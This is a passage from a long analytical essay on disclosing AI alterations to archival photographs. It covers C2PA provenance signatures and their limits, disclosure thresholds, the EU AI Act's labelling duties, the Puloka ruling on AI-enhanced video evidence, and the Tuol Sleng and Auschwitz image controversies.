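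The creation date is 3 March 2026, when the scanner made the file, and the year 1912 does not appear in any of the actions. An archivist can type 1912 into another assertion, and the signature will protect that entry from later changes, whether or not it is right. A manifest would have preserved Hu Wengu's wrong date for the Beijing footage in the same way.

Most archives scanned much of their holdings before the standard existed, so they will not be able to start with a signed scan. The history of a file from 2009 would begin with "opened". The archive can label the file as a scanned negative on its own authority. Checking software then reports the file's provenance as unknown, but does not treat this as an error.

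### What a valid signature proves

According to C2PA's deployment guidance, a check of a picture's credentials has three main results. "Valid" means that nobody has tampered with the manifest or the picture since the signing, although the signer may not be on the Trust List. "Trusted" means the same, except that the signer is on the list. The third result is that the software finds no credentials.

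The difference between "valid" and "trusted" matters for archives because a forger can make a certificate with an archive's name on it and produce a manifest that passes as valid. The name is good evidence only if an independent authority has checked who owns the key.

Even a trusted signature may not identify the archive. *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the signature normally belongs to the vendor of the hardware or software, so a reader who wants to know which institution scanned a negative might find only the name of the company that wrote the editing program. The specification adds a separate assertion in which a person or organisation proves control of a digital identity and states its role. Without this assertion, the entries marked "Archive" in the 1912 example may be missing.

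The signature also cannot prove that the scene is true. In slides from April 2026, Murray and Sternfeld remind archivists that authentic content may still be incorrect. Every signature will pass verification even if the photographer paid the stallholders to pose in 1912.

A signed C2PA manifest does not prove that the scanned print was a genuine original. Somebody could print an AI-generated image of a street in 1912 on old photographic paper, scan the print and sign the scan. The manifest would correctly describe a scanned print. Settling whether the print is from 1912 requires an expert with access to the object or a convincing chain of ownership.

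A valid manifest can also leave out AI work. If a technician colours the scan with AI in a program that doesn't support C2PA and then opens the result in one that does, the manifest will contain nothing false, but its history will start with a coloured file of unknown origin and won't record the colouring.

A missing manifest proves even less. C2PA's advice to treat content "with missing or invalid Content Credentials cautiously" is reasonable for a press picture from an agency that signs everything it publishes, but poor for historical photographs. Nearly all the genuine ones online have no manifest, while a fake generated in 2026 may well get one automatically. FADGI more sensibly treats a stripped manifest as a sign of missing provenance, not necessarily of fakery.

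### Lost manifests and revoked certificates

Manifests often disappear. FADGI calls complete removal the most common form of tampering, and it usually happens by accident, when a social platform compresses an upload or a user takes a screenshot. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and they had to click into the description to find the notice. That autumn, an audit by the publication Indicator found correct AI labels on only about 30 percent of more than 500 test posts.

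Both tests used newly generated material, but an altered historical photograph would go through the same upload systems. If a reader shares the newspaper's market street on one of these platforms, their friends will probably see a colour photograph with no provenance record. This may be improving, as C2PA lists LinkedIn and YouTube among the platforms that display credentials, and TikTok joined the coalition's steering committee in July 2026. But according to the same guidance, most people won't yet recognise the small "Cr" icon that opens the record, and publishers should explain it in plain language beside the picture.

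C2PA has two ways to recover a lost manifest. One is an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels that is designed to survive a screenshot. It holds a short code that leads to a copy of the manifest stored elsewhere. The other is a fingerprint, which software computes from the picture's appearance and looks up in a database. Fingerprinting adds nothing to the file, so it suits archives that don't want to alter their scans.

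Neither watermarks nor fingerprints are reliable alone. C2PA acknowledges that people can remove or fake watermarks and that fingerprint matches are only probable. Matching is harder for historical photographs because the scan, the cleaned version and the coloured version of a 1912 street photograph all look alike. A fingerprint loose enough to recognise a shrunken copy might match the wrong version. A reader with the coloured picture could then get the manifest of the untouched scan, which would be worse than getting none.

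Signing can also fail when a camera attaches a valid signature to a false statement. In September 2025 Nikon suspended the signing service for its Z6 III camera after a photographer showed that the multiple-exposure mode would sign a picture the camera had not taken. Nikon then revoked all the certificates it had issued, including those of people who had used the service honestly.

A stolen key is harder to notice. The thief can sign anything in the owner's name, and FADGI warns that the signed files will pass standard checks until the issuer revokes the certificate. If someone stole the archive's key in January and staff found out in June, every file signed in between would be suspect, including genuine scans. Staff could identify the genuine ones only by comparing them with a separate list of what they had signed.

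Some security researchers think these problems are serious enough to justify waiting before relying on C2PA. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a short paper from April 2026 that summarises a longer technical study, calls C2PA promising but concludes that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. An archive's scans can be used for all three. For now, it is probably sensible to use a manifest as a convenient way to find the archive's own records, and to settle important questions from those records.

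### What archives have done

In January 2025, the Library of Congress formed a C2PA working group for government, libraries, archives and museums. *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity*, by Potter, Brador and Murray, published the group's fourteen questions that July. Several apply closely to the market street case, including how to link a derivative to its authentic original, how to build a history for files that never had a manifest, and how to certify a copy a researcher has ordered.

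A reader objected in the comments that attackers had documented ways around C2PA's safeguards and that simpler and more robust methods existed. The Library replied that C2PA was only one option and that the group would also look at how existing systems store this information.

In the group's white paper, dated February 2026, Murray and Sternfeld regard C2PA as an extension of existing archival practice, not a replacement for it, and as most useful at the point where copies leave the archive. An archive could sign a statement that a file is an access copy and that AI processed it under a written policy. They call for more research, partnerships, pressure on industry and open sharing of results, including failures, but deliberately offer no concrete tools. By then, a newer version of the C2PA standard had already incorporated the group's earlier comments.

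The more practical document is FADGI's draft, which the agencies published for comment on 26 August 2026. It sets out four levels for each of six criteria, from planning to checking that the plan works. For AI attribution, an archive at the lowest level decides where AI may be used on its collections and what staff should record. At the second level, it records AI work in an existing system such as PREMIS. At the third, it requires standard fields for details such as the model and version, and at the top level it tests whether staff have filled them in. Under the draft, archives should also separate what they have verified from what someone has only asserted. An archive can reach the top level without C2PA, which should reassure small archives.

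FADGI's draft definitions need more work because they depend on intent. A process is "AI-assisted" if the AI does not intentionally create, remove or substantially alter meaningful content, as in noise reduction. Generative fill over a damaged part of a photograph is "AI-modified". But a sharpening tool that adds eyelashes that weren't in the original was not meant to create anything, so a technician could honestly record its use as AI-assisted. The same is true of a noise filter that strips the grain from a film. A definition based on what changed in the picture would catch both cases.

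Film and television archives have a separate project. The Trust in Archives Initiative grew in 2025 out of a collaboration between AMIA and the Archival Producers Alliance, whose members find and license footage for documentaries. The press release Trust in Archives Initiative's *New Tools to Support Archives in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), from 15 April, announced five tools:

- questions for checking whether a record is authentic before an archive accepts it
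- stories of real decisions that archives have faced
- shared vocabularies for AI-generated and AI-altered material
- advice on dealing with technology companies
- licence templates for productions that use archival material.

Licences could do more for documentation than any signature. An archive can license a picture to a newspaper on condition that the newspaper keeps the manifest, credits the unaltered scan and describes the colours as added. If the newspaper removes this information, the archive can cite the contract. This only works where the archive controls the rights, and the licence doesn't bind readers who pass the picture on.

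### Cost and privacy

Signing takes more work than writing a note in a database because the software has to compute the signature and sometimes fetch credentials from online services. Earlier C2PA guidance therefore recommends creating manifests as seldom as possible, at significant moments such as an export. A technician who saves a file twenty times in an afternoon would sign it once, at the end.

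Buying the right software is also difficult. C2PA opened a programme in June 2025 to test whether products follow the standard. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. Murray and Sternfeld worry that archives will come to depend on vendors whose systems their own staff don't understand, and lose control over checking and moving their records. They also think that if archives stay out, industry will shape the standard without archives' needs in mind. For a small archive with a few hundred coloured pictures, accurate PREMIS entries and a line of text under each picture would probably be a better use of money than C2PA software.

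A detailed history can expose people. C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information. A technician restoring a family photograph might type "restore the face of Maria, who had smallpox as a child", and the archive would then publish a medical detail along with the picture. Murray and Sternfeld add that names, times and map coordinates pose a risk once they leave the archive, as do many small entries when combined. Someone could use thousands of manifests to work out which technician handled sensitive collections and when.

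Archives can leave such details out of the public manifest and keep them in the internal report. If they notice the details only after publication, they can use a later C2PA manifest to remove the assertion from the earlier one, and the removal stays on record. Copies that people have already downloaded will still contain the prompt, so checking before publication is much safer.

### Keeping signatures checkable for decades

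Archives need signatures to remain verifiable for much longer than the days or weeks that press agencies mostly need, but certificates expire. If an archive's certificate expires in 2028, someone checking a scan in 2050 needs to know that the archive signed it before the certificate expired, not afterwards with the old key. A trusted time-stamp can show this. When the archive signs, an outside service adds its own signature with the date, so the checker can see that the certificate was still valid at that moment.

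But the time-stamp also depends on a certificate, and the company that issued it may close. Signing methods also weaken as computers and mathematics improve. An archive can add a new time-stamp before the old method becomes unsafe, and repeat this for as long as it keeps the file. It should also save the certificates and the proof that nobody had revoked them, since the websites that supply this information today may not exist in 2050.

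Converting a file to a new format breaks the hard binding, because the bytes change even if every pixel stays the same. If the archive converts its TIFF scans to a newer format in 2045, staff would have to sign a new manifest with the old file as its parent, and keep the old file so that its signature can still be checked against it. FADGI asks archives to plan for this and to decide in advance which version counts if the manifest, the database and a separate metadata file disagree.

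Some projects have tried to make the evidence independent of any single institution. Between 2017 and 2019, the UK's National Archives and several partners tested ARCHANGEL, which stored hashes of records on a blockchain, a shared list that many institutions hold and none can change without the others noticing. Murray and Sternfeld report that the trial worked but the system was demanding to run. The video test covered only 256 minutes of material, and the system needs many institutions, ideally far apart, each with enough staff to maintain its part.

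A cheaper safeguard is to check every signature when the file arrives and record the result in PREMIS, with the date and the software used. By 2076 the signature on the market street file may be impossible to check. A historian would then have to rely on the archive's record that it passed in 2026, just as a conservator relies on an old treatment report to know which paste was used in the sleeve.

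## When an alteration must be disclosed

An archive can record every step of an AI treatment in its own files, but most viewers will read only a line or two beside the picture, so the archive has to choose which changes to mention there. If it mentioned all of them, every picture would carry a long notice. Even to make a careful scan of the 1910 portrait, a technician picks a resolution, decides which tones to show as pure black and pure white, and wipes dust off the scanner glass.

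*What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024), a paper on the EU's AI Act, describes corrections that cameras and editing programs make to digital photographs, often automatically. These corrections hide faulty sensor pixels, brighten the dark corners that a lens leaves, and remove noise, sometimes along with fine detail. One program in the paper removes dust spots without human guidance. If all these corrections required a label, nearly every photograph would carry one, and people would soon stop reading them.

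### Four possible thresholds

An archive could decide to disclose:

- any use of AI
- any content that did not come from the source's own data
- any change that could alter what a viewer concludes
- any change that its maker would be embarrassed to reveal.

A rule that requires disclosure of "any use of AI" makes the label depend on the tool. If a technician uses AI to remove dust from a portrait, adjust the contrast, reduce noise, sharpen the face, add colour and fill in a torn corner, the archive has to disclose all six edits, but it can leave them all undisclosed if a retoucher makes the same changes by hand, even with colours chosen from imagination. The rule is easy to apply, but as more programs use AI for small jobs, it will end up requiring a label on everything.

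The other three thresholds depend on the change itself or on its maker:

| Edit to the portrait | Content from outside the source? | Could it alter a viewer's conclusion? | Would it embarrass the maker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust removal | No, if the tool copies neighbouring pixels | Rarely, though a "speck" may be a mole | No |
| Contrast | No | Yes, if it hides a bruise or darkens the skin | Only if the maker meant to mislead |
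| Noise reduction | No for simple averaging; arguably for a trained model | Seldom, unless it smooths away a scar | No |
| Face sharpening | Yes, if a model adds detail | Yes, if someone uses the face to identify the sitter | Perhaps, if the likeness is poor |
| Colourising | Yes | Yes, for the eyes or a uniform | Seldom, since most colourisers advertise it |
| Filled-in corner | Yes, if a model generates it | Hardly for a plain backdrop, a lot for a studio's stamp | Yes, if the stamp is invented |

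Changes in contrast show the difference between the second and third thresholds most clearly. In June 1994 *Time* magazine darkened O. J. Simpson's police photograph for its cover, and critics said that the darker skin made him look more menacing. Darkening the photograph didn't require adding anything to it, so a rule about outside content would not have required a label. The same rule would require one when a model fills in a missing corner with thousands of invented pixels of plain grey backdrop, even if they change nothing a historian could conclude from the portrait.

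Embarrassment is a useful private check because it needs no technical definitions and catches deliberate deceit. It fails as a rule for disclosure when people are proud of their work or haven't noticed what the tool did. For example, Margaret Thompson's missing brooch would embarrass only someone who had noticed it was gone.

The third threshold best fits the purpose of disclosure, which is to keep viewers from drawing false conclusions. But it requires the technician to predict what viewers will want to know. Somebody in 2040 may identify the sitter by the shape of an ear that seemed trivial in 2026. Combining two of the rules would be safer. The archive would disclose any content from outside the source unless it was plainly trivial, and any change of tone that hid or reversed something in the picture. The portrait's caption would then mention the colour, the sharpened face and probably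 the corner, but not the dust.

### Captured pixels only

The photographic federation FIAP and the Photographic Society of America (PSA) have adopted a version of the second threshold for the competitive exhibitions, or salons, that they jointly sponsor. Under FIAP's (2025) statement, photographers may use AI for changes based "exclusively on the existing pixel data captured" in their own photograph, but not to bring in outside image data, textures, objects or scenes. Salon organisers must include the statement in their regulations. This rule is stricter than a duty to disclose, because labelling a prohibited edit doesn't make it acceptable.

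Adjusting contrast clearly passes, as does removing dust using neighbouring pixels, and a generated corner clearly fails. Sharpening is harder to classify. Ordinary sharpening exaggerates the difference between a pixel and its surroundings. If a pixel has a value of 100 and the pixels around it average 110, the program might subtract the difference and make it 90. Anyone with the photograph can repeat the calculation. A generative sharpener might make the same pixel 40, because it has learned from other photographs that faces have eyelashes there. A loose reading allows this edit because the photographer gave the tool only the original photograph, but a strict reading does not, because the eyelash came from other people's pictures.

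The strict reading better explains the federations' ban on outside textures. However, it would also rule out many noise-reduction tools that photographers use routinely, and a judge looking at a finished print would struggle to enforce it.

### The documentary makers' guidelines

The Archival Producers Alliance chose the third threshold. Its founders began meeting in the summer of 2023, after members noticed film-makers using generative AI to make what they called fake archival material. More than 100 professionals signed an open letter that autumn, and the Alliance published its guidelines in 2024. The French version, *Lignes directrices pour l'utilisation de l'IA générative dans les documentaires*, covers new material and any alteration of a primary source that changes its meaning in a way likely to mislead the public. It excludes minor alterations such as retouching, restoration and upscaling.

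Film-makers should also keep a source in its original form or tell the audience that it has been altered. They should not animate a still or colour a black-and-white picture without saying so. Viewers might think that an animated still is real footage of the event. Widening a photograph with generative fill can change its meaning by adding people, buildings or even empty space.

The Alliance separates disclosure within a production from disclosure to the audience. Within the production, it says editors should put a temporary watermark on AI material so that nobody confuses it with archive footage. They should also keep a cue sheet, like those for music, listing each item's prompt, software version, date, reference material and the times it appears. For the audience, the Alliance suggests on-screen text, a distinctive frame, or a narrator who mentions the AI. It advises against relying only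 on a notice at the start or end, since teachers and advertisers often use short clips.

Excluding upscaling is the guidelines' weak point. In 2024 many producers probably thought of it as a technical step, but a generative upscaler can change a face as much as any deliberate edit. The guidelines still leave film-makers to judge in each case where an alteration begins to mislead, so a careful producer could disclose upscaling anyway.

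Most of the visible uptake has been among institutions. The Alliance's directors write in PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries* that their work aligns closely with the American public broadcaster's own standards. FilmAid, a project of the media charity Internews, translated the guidelines into French. The Alliance also helped set up the Trust in Archives Initiative. The Alliance's directors hoped funders, streaming services and festivals would build the principles into their own requirements. Nobody seems to have counted how many films now carry the disclosures, and the guidelines bind only those who have agreed to them.

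### *What Jennifer Did*

The Alliance's founders presented a draft at a documentary conference in April 2024, just as a dispute broke out over *What Jennifer Did*, a Netflix true-crime documentary about Jennifer Pan and a 2010 murder-for-hire plot in Canada. About 28 minutes in, a school friend describes Pan as bubbly, happy and confident, and the film illustrates this with photographs of her.

Tangermann, a writer for the technology site Futurism, reported that the pictures looked AI-generated or AI-manipulated. Pan's hands were mangled, one front tooth was far too long, and objects in the background were distorted. PetaPixel's *Netflix Accused of Using AI Photos in True Crime Documentary* (2024) also pointed out a strange gap in one cheek and a misshapen ear, though another picture had fewer faults. The article suggested the producers might have used one real photograph to generate more.

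The executive producer, Jeremy Grimaldi, said in a statement to the *Toronto Star*, which The Mary Sue quotes, that the photographs of Pan were real and that film-makers use various tools, such as Photoshop. "The foreground is exactly her," he said, and the production had anonymised the background to protect the source. This would explain the odd objects behind Pan, but not the tooth, the ear and the hands, which are all in the foreground.

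Someone may have enlarged or sharpened small photographs with AI, which can easily deform hands and teeth. Creative Bloq argued that Netflix should at least have told viewers if it had done this. Viewers could not tell whether the photographs were upscaled or newly generated. Under the Alliance's guidelines, newly generated photographs would need disclosure, while upscaled ones would fall under the exclusion unless the changes were likely to mislead.

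The film used the pictures as evidence of what Pan was like, so even a small change to her expression could affect what viewers concluded, though a replaced background probably would not. The embarrassment test doesn't help here, because Grimaldi described the editing as normal practice. 404 Media's *Netflix Doc ‘What Jennifer Did’ Uses AI Images* accused Netflix of creating a false historical record. That is a strong charge if the pictures are sharpened snapshots, but the Alliance had the same worry about synthetic material that passes from one film into the next. A one-line disclosure on the screen would have addressed most of this concern.

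### The EU's two duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. Providers must put a machine-readable mark in the images, sound, video and text that their systems generate or manipulate, and must give people a way to detect it. Deployers must label deep fakes in a way that people can see or hear without special software. A C2PA manifest can help a provider meet the marking duty, but a deployer must still add the visible or audible label.

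| Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a system launched on or after 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable mark and means of detection | 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of an older system | The same | 2 December 2026 for the mark |
| Archive, broadcaster or other professional user | Visible or audible disclosure of deep fakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Private person | No duty to label a deep fake under this article | – |

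An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved one of these dates. As Goodwin explains in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), it gave providers of older generative systems four extra months to add marks, while postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems by more than a year. The four months have ended, so as of December 2026 all the duties in the table apply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

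Providers don't have to mark an output if the AI only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the input. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which it adopted on 20 July, gives examples of both exemptions. Several differ sharply from those in the draft that the European Commission had put out for consultation in May:

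| Change | May draft | July guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dust spots left by a dirty lens or sensor | Exempt | Exempt |
| Sharpening | Exempt if "limited" | Exempt if it improves clarity |
| Converting black and white to colour | Needs a mark | Exempt |
| Completing the edge of an image | Not listed | Exempt |
| Deleting or obscuring a background | Needs a mark | Exempt |
| Adding an object | Needs a mark | Needs a mark if it changes the meaning |

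Between May and July, colourising went from an example of a change that needs a mark to an example of one that doesn't. This is hard to reconcile with the general test in the same guidelines, under which editing stops being standard once it materially changes the "meaning, style or intent" of the content. Colouring an unknown woman's dress green surely changes the style, and a historian of clothing would say it changes the meaning too. One could defend an exemption for trivial uses of colour, since marking every tinted holiday snap would make marks less useful, but the guidelines name colour conversion without any such limit.

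The other edits to the portrait are mostly exempt too. Ordinary noise reduction and contrast adjustments need no mark, but extreme contrast changes do if they alter the message. Sharpening the face is exempt until it becomes a "substantial facial modification", for which the guidelines set no measurable limit. A generated corner could be exempt as edge completion if it contains only backdrop, but it would need a mark if it included a person.

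An archive that publishes the picture still has to apply the separate test for deep fakes. The Act defines these as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" broadly, to include things that could plausibly have existed. A picture can be a deep fake even if the archive does not intend to deceive anyone, and the archive has to consider everyone likely to see it, including children and people who know little about AI.

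Under that reading, a colourised street scene might be a deep fake if visitors would take it for a genuine colour photograph. However, the guidelines treat colour correction as a minor change that usually doesn't make a picture a deep fake, and they don't settle whether colourising is a bigger change. Labelling the picture is the cautious choice, and it takes an archive one line of text.

The guidelines are firmer about documentaries than about cinema, where audiences expect special effects, because an untruthful depiction of people or events in a documentary is likely to mislead viewers. Works that are clearly artistic may disclose deep fakes less prominently, so that the label doesn't spoil the work. The ordinary labelling rule applies to works that are both informative and creative. The guidelines don't allow less prominent disclosure for realistic AI videos of Holocaust scenes on social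 media.

The European Commission published the final version of a code of practice on 10 June 2026 and describes it as voluntary. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the code generally calls for providers to apply several layers of machine-readable marking and for deployers to label deep fakes. The code covers how to mark a picture, but for edited images the guidelines matter more because they help an archive determine whether marking is required. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a comparison of the three texts, places manipulation within the marking duty if it goes beyond "standard editing", a term the Commission explains in the guidelines.

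The Commission also encourages platforms and search engines to preserve the marks on copies, but Article 50 does not require it. Providers do not have to record a file's full history either, so a mark can show that AI altered a photograph without showing anything about its earlier state.

### China and California

China's "deep synthesis" regulations, in force since January 2023, explicitly cover image enhancement and restoration. Chinese labelling measures that took effect on 1 September 2025 require providers to put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Providers must also add a visible label when a service generates or significantly changes content in a way that could confuse the public.

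California's AI Transparency Act applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Legislators passed it in 2024 and later moved its start to 2 August 2026. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, and offer a free tool for detecting it. They must also give users the option of a visible label on material the system creates or alters, so a family historian in California who colours a portrait with one of these systems can leave the visible label off.

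### *Washington v. Puloka*

Disclosing an AI alteration may not be enough to make a record admissible in court. In *State of Washington v. Puloka*, the judge knew that AI had altered a video and did not let the jury see it.

The state charged Joshua Puloka with three murders after a shooting in 2021. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of it on an iPhone, but the recording was blurred and low in resolution. The defence hired a videographer to improve it with Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro. The prosecution objected when the defence asked to show the result at trial.

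The trial judge in King County heard experts from both sides. According to Resch, in *When AI Invents the Pixels*, the defence expert had no forensic training. He did not know which videos the model had learned from or whether the tool used generative AI, and he agreed that its workings were opaque. The prosecution's expert, a certified forensic video analyst, testified that the tool had increased the number of pixels about sixteenfold. The tool therefore computed roughly 15 of every 16 pixels, as in the fourfold enlargement of the portrait. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* adds that, according to this expert, the tool also changed shapes and colours.

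Forensic analysts enlarge video too, but they use published formulas. To add a pixel between two recorded pixels with values of 100 and 120, one standard method copies the nearer value and another takes a weighted average, which is 110 at the midpoint. A second analyst can repeat either calculation and get the same answer.

On 29 March 2024 the judge excluded the enhanced video. Washington courts use the *Frye* test, from a 1923 federal case, which requires a new scientific method to be generally accepted in the relevant scientific community. The defence therefore had to show that experts accepted AI enhancement. The judge decided that the relevant experts were forensic video analysts, not film-makers, and that they had not reviewed or accepted the tool and could not reproduce its results.

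The judge also found that the video failed the state's rule that expert evidence must be reliable and helpful. According to the ruling, the video shows what the model "thinks" the jury should see and "does not show with integrity what actually happened". The judge found that the risk of confusing the jury, and of a long "trial within a trial" about how the software worked, outweighed any value the video had.

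The jury saw the original video and convicted Puloka in May 2024. He was sentenced in June to life without parole. When Resch wrote in late 2025, no appeal court had reversed the decision to exclude the enhanced video, and no published American ruling had approved generative enhancement as trial evidence. But a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts. In *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence*, Newman (2024) reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the decision but expected that courts might eventually accept similar tools.

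Testing the model on footage of known scenes would give a judge an error rate, but jurors still could not tell whether the camera recorded a particular object in someone's hand or the model added it.

American federal courts generally accept a duplicate in place of an original, but only if it accurately reproduces the original. Resch argues that a generatively enhanced video does not meet this condition, and that lawyers should treat it as a reconstruction. He also tells defence lawyers to ask whether an expert made several versions with different settings, and why the expert chose the one shown in court. An archive with a full treatment report, including the rejected outputs, could answer both questions.

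### Cameras that invent detail

All these rules compare an altered picture with a source that came straight from the camera, but it is becoming less clear what counts as that source. Even in ordinary digital cameras, most sensors record only red, green or blue at each pixel, and the camera calculates the other two from neighbouring pixels. Newer phones may also use generative models for digital zoom and night photography before the owner sees the picture.

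*Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of camera AI changing the content of photographs. In one, AI zoom turns the letters R and M on a licence plate into A and N, and makes an 8 look like a B. In another, it changes a person's gaze, mouth and teeth. A night-photography model makes a dark picture more attractive but leaves a QR code in it unreadable. The researchers, most of whom worked at Samsung's AI centre in Toronto, consider most invented detail harmless, such as sharper edges. But a witness who photographed the licence plate would have no reason to doubt the altered image.

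They propose a way to get the earlier picture back. For a moment, the camera holds both the image before the AI step and the finished one. It uses that moment to train a small neural network to calculate the difference between them, and stores the network in the photograph's metadata. Later, the owner can run it on the finished picture and subtract the result:

recovered image = finished image − predicted difference

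The network takes up 180 kilobytes, so it fits inside an ordinary JPEG. The reported scores correspond to typical errors, on a scale from 0 to 255, of about 6 for natural images after AI zoom, 7 for text and 4 for night photographs. A network used to undo the night processing without stored data was off by about 18. For natural images after zoom, however, the stored data helped only slightly.

This would make the camera's own alterations reversible. An earlier method from some of the same researchers stored only a mask of the pixels that AI might have invented, not what was there before. Both methods need the manufacturer's cooperation, and a platform that strips metadata from uploads will remove the data that either one stores. Masud and colleagues also tested the recovery on prepared pairs of images, not on pictures from phones in daily use. The recovered image is still an estimate, and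 an error of a few levels that would be invisible in a sky could matter in a faint letter.

Under the federations' rule, a photographer may edit freely with the pixels "captured" in the original photograph. If the phone generated eyelashes before saving the file, they count as captured pixels and the photographer has complied. A disclosure rule has the same problem, because people can't disclose a change they don't know about. Starting in 2028, California will require makers of new cameras and phones to offer a hidden record of the device and the time of capture, but this record won't show which parts of a face the phone generated.

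The judge in *Puloka* could send the jury back to the bystander's recording. In a future case, the phone may have enhanced the recording as it was made, leaving no earlier version. Archives that accept family photographs from phones will have the same problem with the file they catalogue as the original. They should ask donors for the raw sensor file if the phone kept one, and otherwise record the phone's model and software version, and whether the owner used digital zoom or night mode.

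## The people in the picture and who may decide

An archive can ask a donor whether a phone used digital zoom or night mode, but the donor is often not the person in the photograph. The four principles of conservation protect the original and the people who rely on it as evidence, but none of them mentions the person shown. An archive could alter a copy, keep the change small, mark it and document it fully, and still wrong that person.

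### Smiles added at Tuol Sleng

Between 1975 and 1979, the Khmer Rouge government of Cambodia ran a prison known as S-21 in a former secondary school in Phnom Penh. Mydans reports in *Cambodians demand apology for Khmer Rouge images with smiling faces* that about 18,000 people were held there and very few survived. Guards brought prisoners in blindfolded and photographed them moments after removing the blindfolds. The building is now the Tuol Sleng Genocide Museum, where hundreds of the portraits hang.

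On 9 April 2021, Vice published an interview with Matt Loughrey, an Irish artist who ran a business colourising old photographs. Tara Tran, a historian whose grandparents died under the regime, writes for the American Historical Association (2021) that Loughrey had coloured more than 100 of the prison portraits and added smiles to some. Vice said the aim was to "humanize the tragedy". Loughrey told the interviewer that the women in the photographs tended to smile.

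Vice did not print the originals, as The Independent's *Cambodia condemns photo artist who ‘added smiles’ to images* notes, but the museum had put them online, and people were circulating them for comparison within a day. The Cambodian news site VOD also checked the museum's website. None of the women who smiled in Loughrey's pictures smiled in the originals, and only one man had a smirk.

Cambodia's culture ministry demanded on 11 April that Vice and Loughrey remove the pictures. It said Loughrey had never contacted it and that it was considering legal action. Vice took the article down the same day and admitted that the changes went "beyond colorization". By then Senyint Chim had found a coloured portrait of his dead brother, Khva Leang, in the article. Loughrey had not asked the family's permission. The caption called Khva "Bora", and the article said he was a farmer, although he had been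 a teacher.

### Generated portraits of Auschwitz victims

The Auschwitz Museum regularly posts photographs and short biographies of people the Nazis sent to the camp. In May 2025 it found that a Facebook page called "90's History" was rewording these posts and replacing the photographs with AI-generated ones. According to Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media*, the page replaced a grainy photograph of Helena Waterman-de Jong, a Dutch Jewish woman, with a polished portrait. It invented a birthday scene with a cake for Léon Gorfinkel, a French Jewish child who died at Auschwitz. CP24's *‘Incredibly offensive’: Holocaust AI fakes spark alarm* (2025) quotes a museum spokesman who said another post had replaced a Polish man with an image of an Asian man.

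The Auschwitz Museum called the practice "a profound act of disrespect" in a statement on 22 May, reproduced in Notes from Poland's *Auschwitz Museum criticises Musk’s AI for adding dreadlocks to Holocaust victim* (2025). In a longer extract in The Jerusalem Post, the museum answered the defence that such pictures reach more people, arguing that the tragedy did not need to become "more visual, more 'emotional,' or more 'shareable'", and that people should remember it truthfully.

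Meta, which owns Facebook, told the museum that the posts broke none of its rules. That August, after the BBC asked about the pages, Meta removed several of them, but for spam, impersonation and trading in pages. Similar posts continued to appear. *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* (Summers, 2026) describes one with a generated picture of Peter Kraus, a retired doctor in Queensland, at the age of eight. Kraus, who is alive and has written a memoir, said the picture did not look like him and lacked the glasses he wore as a boy. In an open letter, *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (Gedenkstätten Hamburg, 2026), memorial sites asked the platforms to act.

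Both cases violated the four principles, so neither shows by itself that the principles are insufficient. Vice's readers could not tell which smiles were invented, and the Facebook page passed off fabrications as records. A better test is to imagine the same pictures with a label that every viewer reads and understands, and then to imagine that the family had asked for the pictures. Critics raised at least four objections, and these changes would not affect them all in the same way.

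### Misrepresentation

Norng Chanphal, who survived S-21 as a child, told VOD that the altered photographs could make it seem that the prisoners had been fine. A perfect label would remove most of this danger. If a caption states that the man in a photograph was not smiling and links to the original, viewers have no reason to form a false belief about the prison.

Theary Seng, a survivor of the regime who has written about her childhood under it, told Mydans that the victims' humanity was already visible in their eyes, and that Loughrey had added a smile "as if to mock their suffering". She objects to how the picture portrays the prisoner, so a label telling viewers that the smile is false would not answer her objection.

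The family's permission might settle the question of mockery, since a daughter who wants to see her father smile is not mocking him. But he wasn't smiling in the original photograph, so an unlabelled copy would mislead strangers as much as Loughrey's did.

The unaltered portraits can mislead people too. Vann Nath, another survivor, said before his death in 2011 that journalists and critics read defiance or accusation into expressions that were "just pure shock from the flash". This weakens any claim that the originals show what the prisoners felt. But it doesn't help Loughrey's case, because a museum can explain the flash in a caption, whereas the invented smile hides the expression that the caption would explain.

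### Consent of the dead

The prisoners never agreed to Loughrey's changes, but they also never agreed to the photographs, the museum's display, or the Museum of Modern Art's 1997 exhibition of 22 of the portraits in New York. If lack of consent alone ruled out a use, nobody could show the pictures.

The museum has a better justification than Loughrey because its display shows what the regime did to these people, which many of them would probably have wanted known. They seem less likely to have wanted to be shown smiling at the people who were about to kill them.

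A relative may have a good reason to want a portrait altered. For some victims, the only surviving portrait may be one that their killers took, and a relative might well prefer to remember a face without terror in it. A clearly marked altered copy for the family's own use could give them that. The relative's wish is the best available guide to what the dead person would have wanted, but relying on it still involves guessing, and relatives can disagree. In many cases no close relative survived to ask.

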